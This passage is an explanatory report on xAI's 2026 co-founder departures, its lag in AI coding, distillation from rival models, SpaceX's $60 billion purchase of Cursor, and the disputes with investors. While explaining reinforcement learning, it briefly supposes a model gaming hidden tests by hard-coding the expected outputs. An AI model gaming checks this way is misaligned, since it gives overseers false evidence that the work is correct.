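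Zhang's launch statement is a better clue to what he wanted. He wrote that he believed in small teams with a single purpose, and Wu had also written about small teams in his farewell. Epochal's core group includes two other former employees, Alex Bocharoff and Frank Luan, who had led a data team at xAI. xAI was a small team with a single purpose in 2023, but by 2026 it was one division of a rocket company, responsible for a chatbot, a video generator, a social network and an office-work agent. This fits Musk's remark about people who prefer the early stages of a company, but on this reading the founders themselves decided they no longer suited xAI.

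The Next Web argued that the causes were mainly organisational, because all the co-founders had left while xAI had plenty of money and computing power. That is good evidence that they didn't leave for lack of either, but it doesn't rule out the appeal of starting a company, which would have existed even if xAI had been well run. The article also says that every co-founder had "chosen to leave", which is doubtful for Zhang and unproven for Nordeen.

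### Health and rest

Yang's illness is the best-documented reason for any of the departures in 2026. He stayed on as an informal adviser, which would be odd if he had fallen out with the company. However, he believed that overwork had brought on his symptoms. If he was right, the long hours that drew complaints contributed to at least one co-founder's exit.

Pohlen also planned to rest, and may have been worn out after nearly three years. But tired people don't usually take over a project in serious trouble unless they expect to stay. Something may have changed during his short time at Macrohard, or he may have agreed to take over only briefly. Neither he nor Musk has said which.

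## Why was xAI behind in AI coding?

xAI fell behind in AI coding because it started late and then kept losing the people in charge of catching up. Anthropic opened its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. xAI released its first coding model that August and had no coding agent of its own until May 2026. Some analysts suggest that it also lacked data from working programmers, which is plausible given how labs build coding agents, but harder to prove.

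### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A coding agent combines a model, which can only produce text, with an ordinary program. The program carries out the model's requests to search files, edit them or run commands, then returns the results to the model.

Suppose an online shop shows ten products on each page and calculates the number of pages like this, where // means "divide and drop the remainder":

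pages = items // 10 + 1

The code calculates 3 pages for 21 products, which is right, but it also calculates 3 for 20, so customers find an empty last page. A programmer writes two tests, one requiring 2 pages for 20 products and the other requiring 3 pages for 21, and asks the agent to fix the bug.

1. The program sends the model the bug report, the names of the files and a description of the available tools.
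2. The model asks to search for the word "pages". The program runs the search and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
3. The model asks to delete "+ 1". The program edits the file and runs the tests. For 20 products the answer is now 2, but for 21 it is also 2, so the second test fails.
4. The program adds the error message to the text. The model sees that it needs to round up, and proposes (items + 9) // 10. This gives 2 for 20 products and 3 for 21, so both tests pass.
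5. The program shows the programmer the change and asks for approval.

A coding agent's performance depends almost as much on the program around the model as on the model itself. According to Verdent, a maker of coding tools, that program controls which files and commands the model can reach, how tests run, and what happens when an attempt fails. The same model can therefore do well in one agent and badly in another.

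### How labs train the model

Pretraining comes first and gives the model its basic knowledge of programming. Much of the code the model learns from is public, so any lab with enough chips can do this stage reasonably well.

Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to complete whole tasks. The lab collects thousands of problems like the page-count bug, each with tests that the model can neither see nor change. Otherwise the model might learn to return 2 for 20 products and 3 for 21, and get every other number wrong. The model attempts each problem many times, and an attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. One common method compares each score with the average for that problem:

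advantage = score − average score

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The lab therefore needs problems its current model solves only some of the time, and has to find harder ones as the model improves.

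Records of real use show what programmers ask for, where a coding agent gets stuck, and which of its changes people keep, undo or correct by hand. They also cover qualities that tests usually miss, such as whether the code is easy to read. Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor* argues that a company with its own coding tool gets this feedback for training better models, as well as subscription revenue. But some customers, particularly businesses, may not allow a lab to train on their code, so a large user base doesn't guarantee a large supply of training data.

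A lab with many chips and few coding users is therefore well placed to pretrain models and run millions of attempts, but it is at a disadvantage in choosing the right problems, improving the surrounding program and learning from what users do.

### xAI's first coding model

xAI went through most of these stages for Grok Code Fast 1, released on 28 August 2025. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), the company said that it had designed the model from scratch, pretrained it on text rich in programming, and then trained it on data that reflected real pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared project. Experienced developers also rated its work on everyday tasks.

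xAI did not have its own tool to put Grok Code Fast 1 in, so it released the model through other companies' products, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot. GitHub's *Grok Code Fast 1 is rolling out in public preview* (2025) described the model as an option that users had to turn on. The companies running these products were the first to see which of the model's changes programmers kept. xAI did get some feedback. It worked with its partners during training, released the model quietly a week early under the name "sonic", and updated it in response to users' comments.

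xAI aimed for speed and a low price rather than the highest possible ability. Price matters because an agent's model normally rereads the whole history of the task at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a task of 40 steps involves reading:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 tokens

Labs can store most of this text in processed form and charge less for it. xAI charged $0.20 per million new input tokens and $0.02 per million stored ones, and reported that its partners' requests regularly used stored text more than 90% of the time. If 90% of the 820,000 tokens were stored, the total would be about 3 cents instead of 16.

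According to The Decoder, early users found the model fast but said it struggled with complex tasks and often made mistakes. That trade-off is reasonable for small edits, but it is a serious weakness in an agent that works alone for an hour, because one early mistake can spoil the rest of the work.

### How far behind was xAI in March 2026?

By March, Musk accepted that Grok trailed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and he said so at the Abundance Summit, according to The Decoder. xAI staff had told the Financial Times that Grok scored below Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on coding benchmarks, The Next Web reported.

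The best-known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. Human reviewers checked the problems (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The model receives a project's code and a written description of a problem, and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. AI Scroll's *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Have Left as Internal Exposures Reveal Grok's Crisis* gives SWE-bench scores for Grok and Claude. The lower Grok score comes from the testing company Vals AI.

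Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, evaluated Grok 4.20, the general model that xAI released in March. Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* lists the results of the two coding tests, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* gives the overall scores.

| Test and date | What it measures | Grok | Rivals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | Solving reported problems in real software | 70.8% (Grok Code Fast 1, tested by xAI) | — | xAI |
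| SWE-bench, early 2026 | The same kind of work | 58.6% (tested by Vals AI) | 79.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | AI Scroll |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, March 2026 | Long tasks carried out by typing commands | 40.9% (Grok 4.20) | — | Design for Online |
| SciCode, March 2026 | Writing programs for scientific problems | 44.7% (Grok 4.20) | — | Design for Online |
| Intelligence Index, March 2026 | Ten tests of general ability, including the two above | 48 (Grok 4.20) | 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | The Decoder |

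The SWE-bench comparison from early 2026 is the most direct measure of the gap, though it comes from a minor site. Grok failed on about 41% of the problems, roughly twice Claude's 21%. The difference grows when a job has several parts. If a job consisted of five such problems and success on each were independent, Grok would finish the job about 7% of the time and Claude about 31%.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to xAI, because the Grok score is probably from a model older than Grok 4.20, whereas Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026) described the March model as generally better than its predecessors, with room for improvement in some areas.

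AI Scroll also reports that xAI's own SWE-bench result for Grok was 72–75%, at least 13 percentage points above the Vals AI figure. The gap could exist without cheating, because a developer can test its own model with a surrounding program that suits it, while an outside tester usually gives every model the same one. Scores from different testers are therefore a poor basis for comparing models, and xAI's 70.8% in 2025 is weak evidence of how Grok compared with Claude.

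According to Teslarati, the forecaster Peter Wildeford used benchmarks and press reports to estimate that xAI and Meta were about seven months behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were virtually tied for first place. The estimate covered AI in general, not only coding.

Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some xAI staff used Claude and other alternatives. These employees had reason to prefer their own company's product, so this is good evidence that the gap mattered in daily work as well as on tests.

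xAI did not launch Grok Build, its equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Code, until 14 May 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026), it was then an early test version for paying subscribers. Three months earlier, in February, Anthropic had cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits, or saved sets of changes, on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. That share had doubled in a month, and the number of people using Claude Code each week had doubled since 1 January.

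### The forecasts of catching up

Musk gave several dates for catching up, and those dates got later during the spring. At the staff meeting in February he expected Grok's coding model to be "state-of-the-art in two to three months", meaning between mid-April and mid-May. Later that month he wrote on X that it would be close to its rivals by April, equal in May and ahead in June, once Colossus 2 was running at full capacity, according to Replicant Report's *Capability Convergence* (2026). AIgazine gives the same three months but says he predicted parity with Claude in April and "rough equality" in May, which makes less sense.

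Musk also predicted that the best coding models would eventually make so few mistakes that users could hardly tell them apart, like self-driving cars that all drive perfectly. If so, a late entrant could still do well. But models that all write correct code might still differ in price, speed and how well their code matches what the user wants.

On 11 March Musk told the Abundance Summit that xAI would catch up by the middle of the year. Three days later he answered Wildeford's estimate by writing that xAI would "catch up this year". He was now talking about xAI as a whole, so he hadn't necessarily given up on the earlier date.

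The mid-year target was ambitious but plausible. On 8 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Grok 4.5 in Grok Build on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex on an index of three coding tests.

### Why coding was worth so much

Coding had become one of the most profitable uses of AI, but xAI was earning very little from it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Code had a revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) of more than $2.5 billion, nine months after its general release. That figure had more than doubled in about six weeks and made up roughly 18% of Anthropic's total run rate of $14 billion.

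By comparison, SpaceX's whole AI segment, including advertising on X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. The segment earned that over a full year, while Claude Code would have had to keep up its February pace for a year to reach $2.5 billion. Anthropic also published its numbers while announcing a $30 billion investment, so it had reason to present the business favourably. Even so, revenue from a single coding product was approaching that of xAI and X combined.

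The $2.5 billion also understates how much Anthropic made from programmers, because companies that made other coding tools paid to use its models. In March 2025, before Claude Code's general release, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers using its models through their own software, according to Sacra. Claude was the default model in several coding tools, including Cursor, which had a $2 billion run rate by 2026, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026).

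Businesses supplied more than half of Claude Code's revenue, and their subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of the year. The business market was difficult for xAI because most people knew Grok as a consumer chatbot on a social network. The Next Web added that the scandal over Grok's sexualised fake images had made the product harder to sell to businesses.

A good coding agent also helps a lab build its next model. At xAI's February meeting, one presenter described letting Grok spend hours checking complex changes to xAI's training software. He said that "the current generation of Grok code is training the next generation", according to *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster*. If AI research now works this way, a lab with a weaker coding agent improves more slowly and can fall further behind.

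### Reliance on Claude

xAI's engineers knew the value of a good coding agent because they were using a rival's model. They wrote code with Claude through Cursor until Anthropic cut them off in January 2026, according to VentureBeat, which credits the journalist Kylie Robison with the story. Yuhuai Wu, who was still at xAI, told staff that Cursor had described the change as a new Anthropic policy for all its major competitors. Anthropic's terms also prohibit customers from using its services to build a competing product.

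Wu called the loss of access to Anthropic's models both bad and good news. "We will get a hit on productivity," he wrote, but the cutoff would push xAI to develop its own coding product and models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*. Judging by the memo, xAI had not treated building its own coding tool as urgent before then, though Claude Code had been on general sale for about eight months.

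xAI had also used Claude to train its models. The Information reported, citing six people involved with the work, that xAI kept trying to use Anthropic's technology after losing access. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* summarises the details. For months xAI trained its coding model directly on Claude's answers. After January, its engineers continued through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, an intermediary service. Musk had separately admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called this standard practice in the industry.

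This technique is called distillation. The student model learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, with the same measure of error as in pretraining. In the page-count example, Grok would learn from a record of Claude searching the file, reading the failed test and rounding up. Distillation can quickly teach a weak model to solve problems it would almost never solve by trial and error. But the student also copies the teacher's mistakes and trains only on the situations in the records. Distillation alone therefore tends to leave the student behind its teacher, though reinforcement learning can improve it further.

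The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that Anthropic had probably cut xAI off to prevent distillation. The later report makes that guess more plausible but doesn't show what Anthropic knew in January.

### What held xAI back?

The release dates show that xAI started late on coding, but this can't fully explain why it was behind, because its video team also started late and caught up quickly. A presenter at the February meeting said the team had no code for this type of model six months earlier and now topped several leaderboards. Musk promised to "do the same thing with coding".

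The coding team had much less stable leadership. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that four leaders of Grok's coding work left within months. At the February meeting, a presenter said xAI had put its best engineer in charge of coding. This was apparently Manuel Kroiss, though the transcript garbles the name. Kroiss had left by the end of March.

The same transcript may explain why reporters disagreed about Guodong Zhang's job. The presenter said he worked alongside the coding leader, then seems to have introduced Imagine, the video product that Zhang ran. If the presenter was Zhang, he had a part in both coding and Imagine.

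A presenter at the February meeting recalled that the pretraining team had about 15 people at the time of Grok 3. According to The Decoder's summary of The Information's report, the team later shrank to fewer than five, and it lost two or three weeks of work when an employee accidentally deleted important training data. The report came out after SpaceX had begun renting computers to Anthropic later in 2026, so some of this may have happened after Musk admitted the gap in March. The deletion was also too small a setback to explain a gap of several months.

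It is doubtful that xAI mainly needed more computing power, as Musk implied when he predicted that Grok would take the lead once Colossus 2 was fully running. At a meeting in February, a presenter said that xAI already had the equivalent of a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for training its coding model. Musk had told the same meeting that xAI was only about to reach that number, but either way it had an enormous amount of hardware. In April, Michael Nicolls complained that xAI's training runs were performing poorly, which suggests that the company was wasting much of that capacity.

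The remaining explanation is that xAI had too little data from real programmers. PitchBook's analysts thought Cursor's usage records and coding data could strengthen Grok, which implies that xAI didn't have enough of its own. The success of xAI's video team fits this explanation. xAI could offer Imagine to everyone on X, and by February users were making close to 50 million videos a day, but X didn't give xAI a similarly large group of professional programmers.

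Anthropic's history is a reason not to give this too much weight, because it shows that a lab can build an excellent coding model while other companies own the tools. Anthropic became the default supplier of models to coding tools before the general release of Claude Code. It may still have learned a great deal from its partners, because programmers used Claude so heavily. xAI had some of the same partners from August 2025, but it needed a model good enough for programmers to choose over Claude.

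## Whom did xAI hire, and why did SpaceX then buy Cursor?

In March 2026 xAI hired Devendra Chaplot, a researcher who soon took over pretraining, and Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Less than six weeks later SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor, and it completed the purchase in August for $60 billion in shares. Cursor had three things that xAI was short of: a large base of programmers, records of how they worked, and a team that had built a popular coding product.

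### The March recruits

The Information first reported the hiring of Milich and Ginsberg, citing one person with direct knowledge, in the week that Musk admitted Grok was behind in coding. The two former product and engineering leads were to report directly to Musk.

By early April their work had expanded beyond coding, and they were running Grok's chat and voice features and the product side of Imagine. They may also have had a new boss, since in May Wayt listed xAI's new president, Michael Nicolls, as the person in charge of the company.

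On 13 March, the day after Musk wrote that xAI was being rebuilt, Chaplot posted that he was joining "SpaceX and xAI" to work closely with Musk's team "to build superintelligence". According to New India Abroad, he has a doctorate in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University and was on the founding teams of Mistral and Thinking Machines.

Much of Chaplot's earlier research was about navigation, which is quite different from predicting text. He led the development of systems that won the PointNav contest in 2019, in which a simulated robot has to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building, and the ObjectNav contest in 2020, in which it has to find a given object. His experience helping two new companies build models from scratch was more relevant to xAI's needs when Manuel Kroiss, its head of pretraining, left two weeks later.

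The April memo is the last firm evidence of the jobs held by Milich, Ginsberg and Chaplot, and by Beibin Li, who took over the later stages of Grok Code's training. It is uncertain whether any of the four was still there in December, especially since the company lost four leaders of its coding work within months.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, became chief product officer of SpaceX's AI division after the purchase and still held that job in late 2026.

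### An option that cost $10 billion to refuse

When xAI hired Milich and Ginsberg from Cursor, an X user joked that it was a "fractional Cursor acquisition". SpaceX was soon negotiating to buy Cursor itself.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | Cursor grants SpaceX an option to buy it |
| 21 April | SpaceX announces the option |
| 16 June | SpaceX exercises the option and signs a binding agreement |
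| 14 August | SpaceX completes the purchase |
| 28 August | OpenAI gives notice that it will withdraw its models from Cursor |
| 12 November | OpenAI's deadline passes, and it extends Cursor's access |
| 30 November | SpaceX renames Cursor "Grok Build" |
| 2 December | OpenAI announces a new agreement with SpaceX |

The April deal gave SpaceX a *call option*, the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year. The alternative was to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. SpaceX announced the deal on X ahead of a New York Times report that presented it as a completed acquisition, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*.

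In the 72-word announcement, SpaceX did not say whether the agreement was binding or whether other companies could still bid, as analysts at PitchBook noticed. The merger agreement later settled much of this by describing the option as exclusive, as Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* reported.

In its registration statement, SpaceX divided the $10 billion into a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee". It would owe both if it gave up the option or broke the agreement seriously enough to give Cursor the right to end it. The holder of an ordinary option owes nothing more if it lapses, so this one put far more pressure on SpaceX to buy.

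Suppose that SpaceX thought Cursor was worth *V* billion dollars. Its two choices would then leave it with:

Buy: *V* − 60

Walk away: −10

Buying was the better choice if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion to SpaceX. If SpaceX had decided over the summer that Cursor was worth $52 billion, it would have lost $8 billion by buying and $10 billion by refusing. In practice, the loss from refusing would have been slightly smaller, because SpaceX would have kept whatever it had gained from the joint work. Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing*, called the purchase "highly likely" because of the fees.

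SpaceX would also pay for Cursor in shares, whereas after its stock market listing it would have to pay the fees in cash. That matters if the shares were overpriced, as Tully suspected. Let *f* be the true value of a SpaceX share divided by its market price. Handing over $60 billion of shares then really costs the existing owners about 60*f*, and buying is better when:

*V* > 60*f* − 10

If the shares were worth half their market price, *f* would be 0.5, and SpaceX would do better to buy Cursor even if Cursor were really worth only $21 billion. The more sceptical an investor was about SpaceX's share price, the more sense it made to use the shares to buy Cursor.

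An option also suited SpaceX's timetable. In April its shares had no public market price, so Cursor's owners would have had to accept an estimate of the shares' value. After the June listing, SpaceX could pay with publicly traded shares. The delay also gave the two companies a few months to find out whether they could work together.

### How many shares was $60 billion?

SpaceX exercised the option four days after its shares began trading, in a binding deal that The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* described as a way to help Grok catch up on code. Each Cursor share, common or preferred, would convert into SpaceX stock, according to Quartz (2026). The agreement fixed the total in dollars and left the number of SpaceX shares open:

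number of shares = $60 billion ÷ average SpaceX price over the seven trading days before completion

Cursor's owners would have received about 444 million shares at the listing price of $135, or 300 million at $200. This arrangement protected them if the share price fell before completion, but they gave up any gain if it rose.

As SpaceX's share price rose, buying Cursor would dilute its other shareholders less. Before the listing, Tully estimated the dilution at around 3.5%. By 17 June the shares were trading above $200 and the company was worth $2.64 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). At that value, the $60 billion purchase price was about 2.3% of SpaceX. The final dilution depended on the share price in August.

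Under the June agreement, SpaceX would owe $10 billion if the deal collapsed in certain circumstances and $4 billion if it failed on antitrust grounds, according to Capital Brief. Antitrust authorities can block a merger that would reduce competition, and both companies made coding agents. SpaceX completed the purchase within two months.

### Was the price too high?

SpaceX agreed to pay slightly more than double the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor five months earlier, in November 2025. Part of the difference is normal, because SpaceX was buying control, for which buyers usually pay extra, while the November investors bought small stakes.

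Most of the increase matches the growth of Cursor's business. Its annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion in November, and it reached $3 billion in late April, according to a Bloomberg figure that Capital Brief cites. That gives:

November 2025: $29.3 billion ÷ $1 billion ≈ 29 times revenue

April 2026: $60 billion ÷ $3 billion = 20 times revenue

PitchBook calculated a price of 30 times revenue in April because it used an older revenue figure of $2 billion. By either figure, SpaceX paid about the same per dollar of revenue as the November investors had, or somewhat less.

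That doesn't make Cursor cheap, since the November price was already very high. PitchBook's analysts subtitled their note "$60 billion more reasons to question the AI thesis". Tully pointed out that Cursor had not disclosed its profits, which are especially important for a company that pays much of its revenue to its model suppliers. The $60 billion price was also nearly a quarter of what SpaceX had paid for all of xAI in February.

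### What each side gained

Cursor needed computing power to train Composer, its own family of coding models, and the deal gave it access to Colossus. Each version of Composer had used more computing than the last. For Composer 1.5, Cursor increased its reinforcement learning more than twentyfold. For Composer 2, it added continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on a further large body of text. In a statement that 9to5Mac (2026) reproduced, the company wrote that it had "wanted to push our training efforts much further" but had been "bottlenecked by compute".

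Cursor used the new computing capacity for more than coding. After it began leasing computers from xAI in April, it started developing a general-purpose agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Cowork, Kay reported in *Cursor Is Developing an AI Agent to Compete With Claude Cowork*, citing two people familiar with the project.

xAI had the opposite shortage. It had plenty of chips but few professional programmers using its products, while Cursor had more than a million users a day. In its filing, SpaceX listed the records it hoped to use to improve Grok: programmers' requests, their repeated attempts at a problem, and their decisions about how to design software.

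For example, a programmer asks for a faster search function, rejects the first version because it is hard to read, then asks for a simpler one and accepts it. Both versions might pass every automatic test, so only the programmer's choice shows that the second is better. A lab can collect many such choices from those records and train a separate model to score the accepted versions higher. That model can then grade Grok's code during reinforcement learning, so that Grok learns to write code that runs and that programmers will keep.

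Cursor also let SpaceX offer Grok to people who were already writing software. xAI had released its first coding model through Cursor in 2025, when it was one of several suppliers and had no control over the product. As the owner, SpaceX could decide which model users saw first.

TechCrunch's *SpaceX is working with Cursor* argued that the deal also exposed a weakness the two companies shared, because neither had a model that matched the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. More computing power and better data could improve their models but would not guarantee a lead over rivals that also had plenty of both.

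The companies began working together well before the purchase. In the weeks after SpaceX obtained the option, Cursor employees visited xAI's offices to meet the staff and discuss their work, The Information reported. More exits from xAI followed, including a round of cuts. The reported sequence doesn't establish that Cursor's employees influenced who stayed, since xAI had been cutting staff for months before they arrived.

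In June SpaceX announced that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor "for the past few months". The model was to appear in both companies' coding products.

Cursor also lost 45 employees between April and shortly after the acquisition closed, according to Gizmodo, citing The Information. Its total staff still grew because it was hiring quickly. Those who stayed moved to the messaging system of SpaceX's AI division, and the company encouraged them to read *Liftoff*, a history of SpaceX's early years. If talent was part of what SpaceX had paid for, the 45 departures were a real loss, though a much smaller one than losing Cursor's founders would have been.

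### Why Cursor needs its rivals' models

Cursor began as a way to use other companies' models. Semafor explained that customers pay a monthly subscription and choose from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and that Cursor pays those developers for the computing its customers use. Many programmers want this choice because models have different strengths, and the best one for a job may change within weeks. If Cursor offered only Grok and Composer, a customer who preferred Claude could switch to Claude Code.

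The arrangement has an obvious weakness, which is that Cursor's suppliers also sell competing products. It can be expensive as well. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and uses outside models that cost Cursor $16, leaving $4 to cover everything else. If Cursor moved half of that work to a model of its own that cost a quarter as much to run, its costs would be:

$8 for outside models + $2 for its own model = $10

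Cursor would then keep $10 instead of $4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Cursor wanted better models of its own and why SpaceX's computers were attractive to it. Semafor suggested that rising prices for Claude Code gave Grok an opening as a cheaper alternative.

The saving depends on Cursor's customers accepting Grok as a substitute. Until Grok matched its rivals at everything Cursor's users did, SpaceX needed models from the companies it had bought Cursor to beat. The purchase was also awkward for Anthropic, because Cursor had been one of its biggest customers.

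### Musk's testimony about OpenAI's models

OpenAI already distrusted Musk's companies, and his testimony in April 2026 gave it another reason to. He was in court for his $150 billion lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. He testified that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and argued that AI companies generally do this to one another.

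"Partly" could mean that Grok's developers used OpenAI's answers for a small part of its later training or for something much more important. The testimony does establish that xAI used them, and it is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts of xAI's use of Claude. Musk later lost the case because the jury found that he had sued too late.

### OpenAI leaves Cursor, then stays

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI told SpaceX that Cursor would lose access to OpenAI's models on 12 November. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. The 76 days were the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing models but would not get new ones, such as the forthcoming Astra.

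OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited Twitter's breach of a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the social network, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

The second example goes slightly further than Musk's reported testimony. Musk admitted to distillation, and OpenAI concluded that this broke its terms. That conclusion is reasonable, because the terms restrict using OpenAI's answers to build competing models. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms were similar.

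Owning Cursor would also have made distillation easier. When a programmer uses an OpenAI model in Cursor, the editor receives the model's answers along with the code they are meant to change. Records from millions of these tasks would be excellent training data for Grok. OpenAI did not accuse SpaceX in its post of using Cursor this way.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells Codex, a direct competitor to Cursor. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, argued that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Programmers who wanted OpenAI's newest model would have had another reason to leave Cursor.

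The planned cutoff had a large exception, because programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. These are codes that let software use a model and charge the key's owner. The exception is hard to explain by the worry about distillation, since the models' answers would still have appeared in SpaceX's editor. But each programmer would have had a separate agreement with OpenAI, and SpaceX would no longer have been the customer.

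On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", previously the name of xAI's own coding agent. *OpenAI 与 SpaceX 达成协议，将 AI 模型接入 Grok Build* (李, 2026) reports that the older agent, which runs in a command-line terminal, became a companion to the renamed editor. The editor still offered other companies' models.

OpenAI dropped the withdrawal two days later. Under a new agreement, the editor would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and OpenAI would give more developers and businesses access to Astra. OpenAI said the two teams had made "important technical progress" that let it keep its models in the editor (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

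The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their answers, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). That supports OpenAI's original explanation, since a company that only wanted to weaken a competitor would have had little reason to give it Astra. But the threat also strengthened OpenAI's negotiating position, and the companies did not disclose the financial terms. SpaceX may have paid more for the models, accepted tighter limits on their use, or both.

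## What were investors told about the departures?

SpaceX told investors that xAI had changed its personnel and reorganised, but gave few details. SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that SpaceX had left out the co-founders' exits and Musk's statement about rebuilding xAI. Tesla had bought a stake in xAI before most of the exits.

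### Tesla's $2 billion

On 16 January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI's preferred stock, a class of shares that usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares if a company is sold or fails. Tesla disclosed the investment to its shareholders on 28 January, in its results for the last quarter of 2025. It described the terms as consistent with those other investors in the same funding round had accepted, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026). Six weeks after the disclosure, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right".

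Eight of the eleven co-founders were still at xAI when Tesla signed, and Greg Yang announced his exit four days later. Tesla therefore couldn't have warned its shareholders about most of the departures. Musk ran both companies, but his opinion of xAI at the time is harder to establish. In early February, The Information reported that he was dissatisfied with Grok's progress. Electrek asked whether Tesla's board had understood what it was buying, and neither Musk nor the board has answered in detail.

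The investment did well on paper. SpaceX's purchase of xAI turned Tesla's stake into SpaceX shares. If Tesla paid the same $75.46 a share as other investors in the round and received the standard exchange rate, its holding would have changed like this:

1. $2 billion ÷ $75.46 ≈ 26.5 million xAI shares
2. 26.5 million × 0.1433 ≈ 3.8 million SpaceX shares
3. 3.8 million × 5 ≈ 19 million shares, after SpaceX split each share into five in May
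4. 19 million × $135 ≈ $2.56 billion at the June listing price

That is a gain of about 28% in five months, though SpaceX restricted sales by existing shareholders after the listing. Most of SpaceX's value came from its other businesses and its prospects as a whole, so the gain is not evidence that xAI was in good shape.

Tesla was also supposed to get a joint project. In March Musk described Macrohard, the office-work agent, as part of the investment agreement. But on 1 June, more than four months after Tesla agreed to invest, SpaceX wrote that the two companies had not settled the financial terms, the ownership of the intellectual property or how long the collaboration would last.

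### The shareholders' lawsuit

Tesla shareholders sued Musk over xAI in June 2024, long before the $2 billion investment. The suit is *derivative*, meaning that the shareholders are suing on Tesla's behalf and any damages would go to Tesla. The plaintiffs are the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual shareholders. They accuse Musk of "brazen disloyalty" and say that at least 11 Tesla employees left to join xAI, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*.

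The complaint also names Tesla's directors. The plaintiffs called it "preposterous" that the head of a large public company could start a competitor with his board's evident approval, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024).

A Delaware court combined the case with other shareholder suits filed just before Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* describes the claim as one of stolen corporate opportunities. Under this theory, an executive who finds a promising business in the company's field should offer it to the company first.

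On 13 April 2026 a Delaware judge, Bonnie David, dismissed the combined case, citing a bylaw that Tesla had adopted after the move. The ruling effectively sent the dispute to Texas, where the law lets companies restrict derivative suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). Since 2025 Tesla's bylaws have required shareholders to hold at least 3% of its stock to bring such a suit, which would be $30 billion of shares if Tesla is worth $1 trillion.

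The plaintiffs appealed to Delaware's highest court on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026), and the appeal was still pending in the latest coverage. The judge's ruling was about where the shareholders could sue and did not decide whether Musk had wronged Tesla.

Musk's admission in March could help either side. If xAI was badly built, the business he allegedly took from Tesla may have been worth less than the plaintiffs believe. But the admission makes Tesla's later investment in xAI look worse, and shareholders could argue that the board did not vet xAI carefully enough.

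### What SpaceX wrote about xAI's staff

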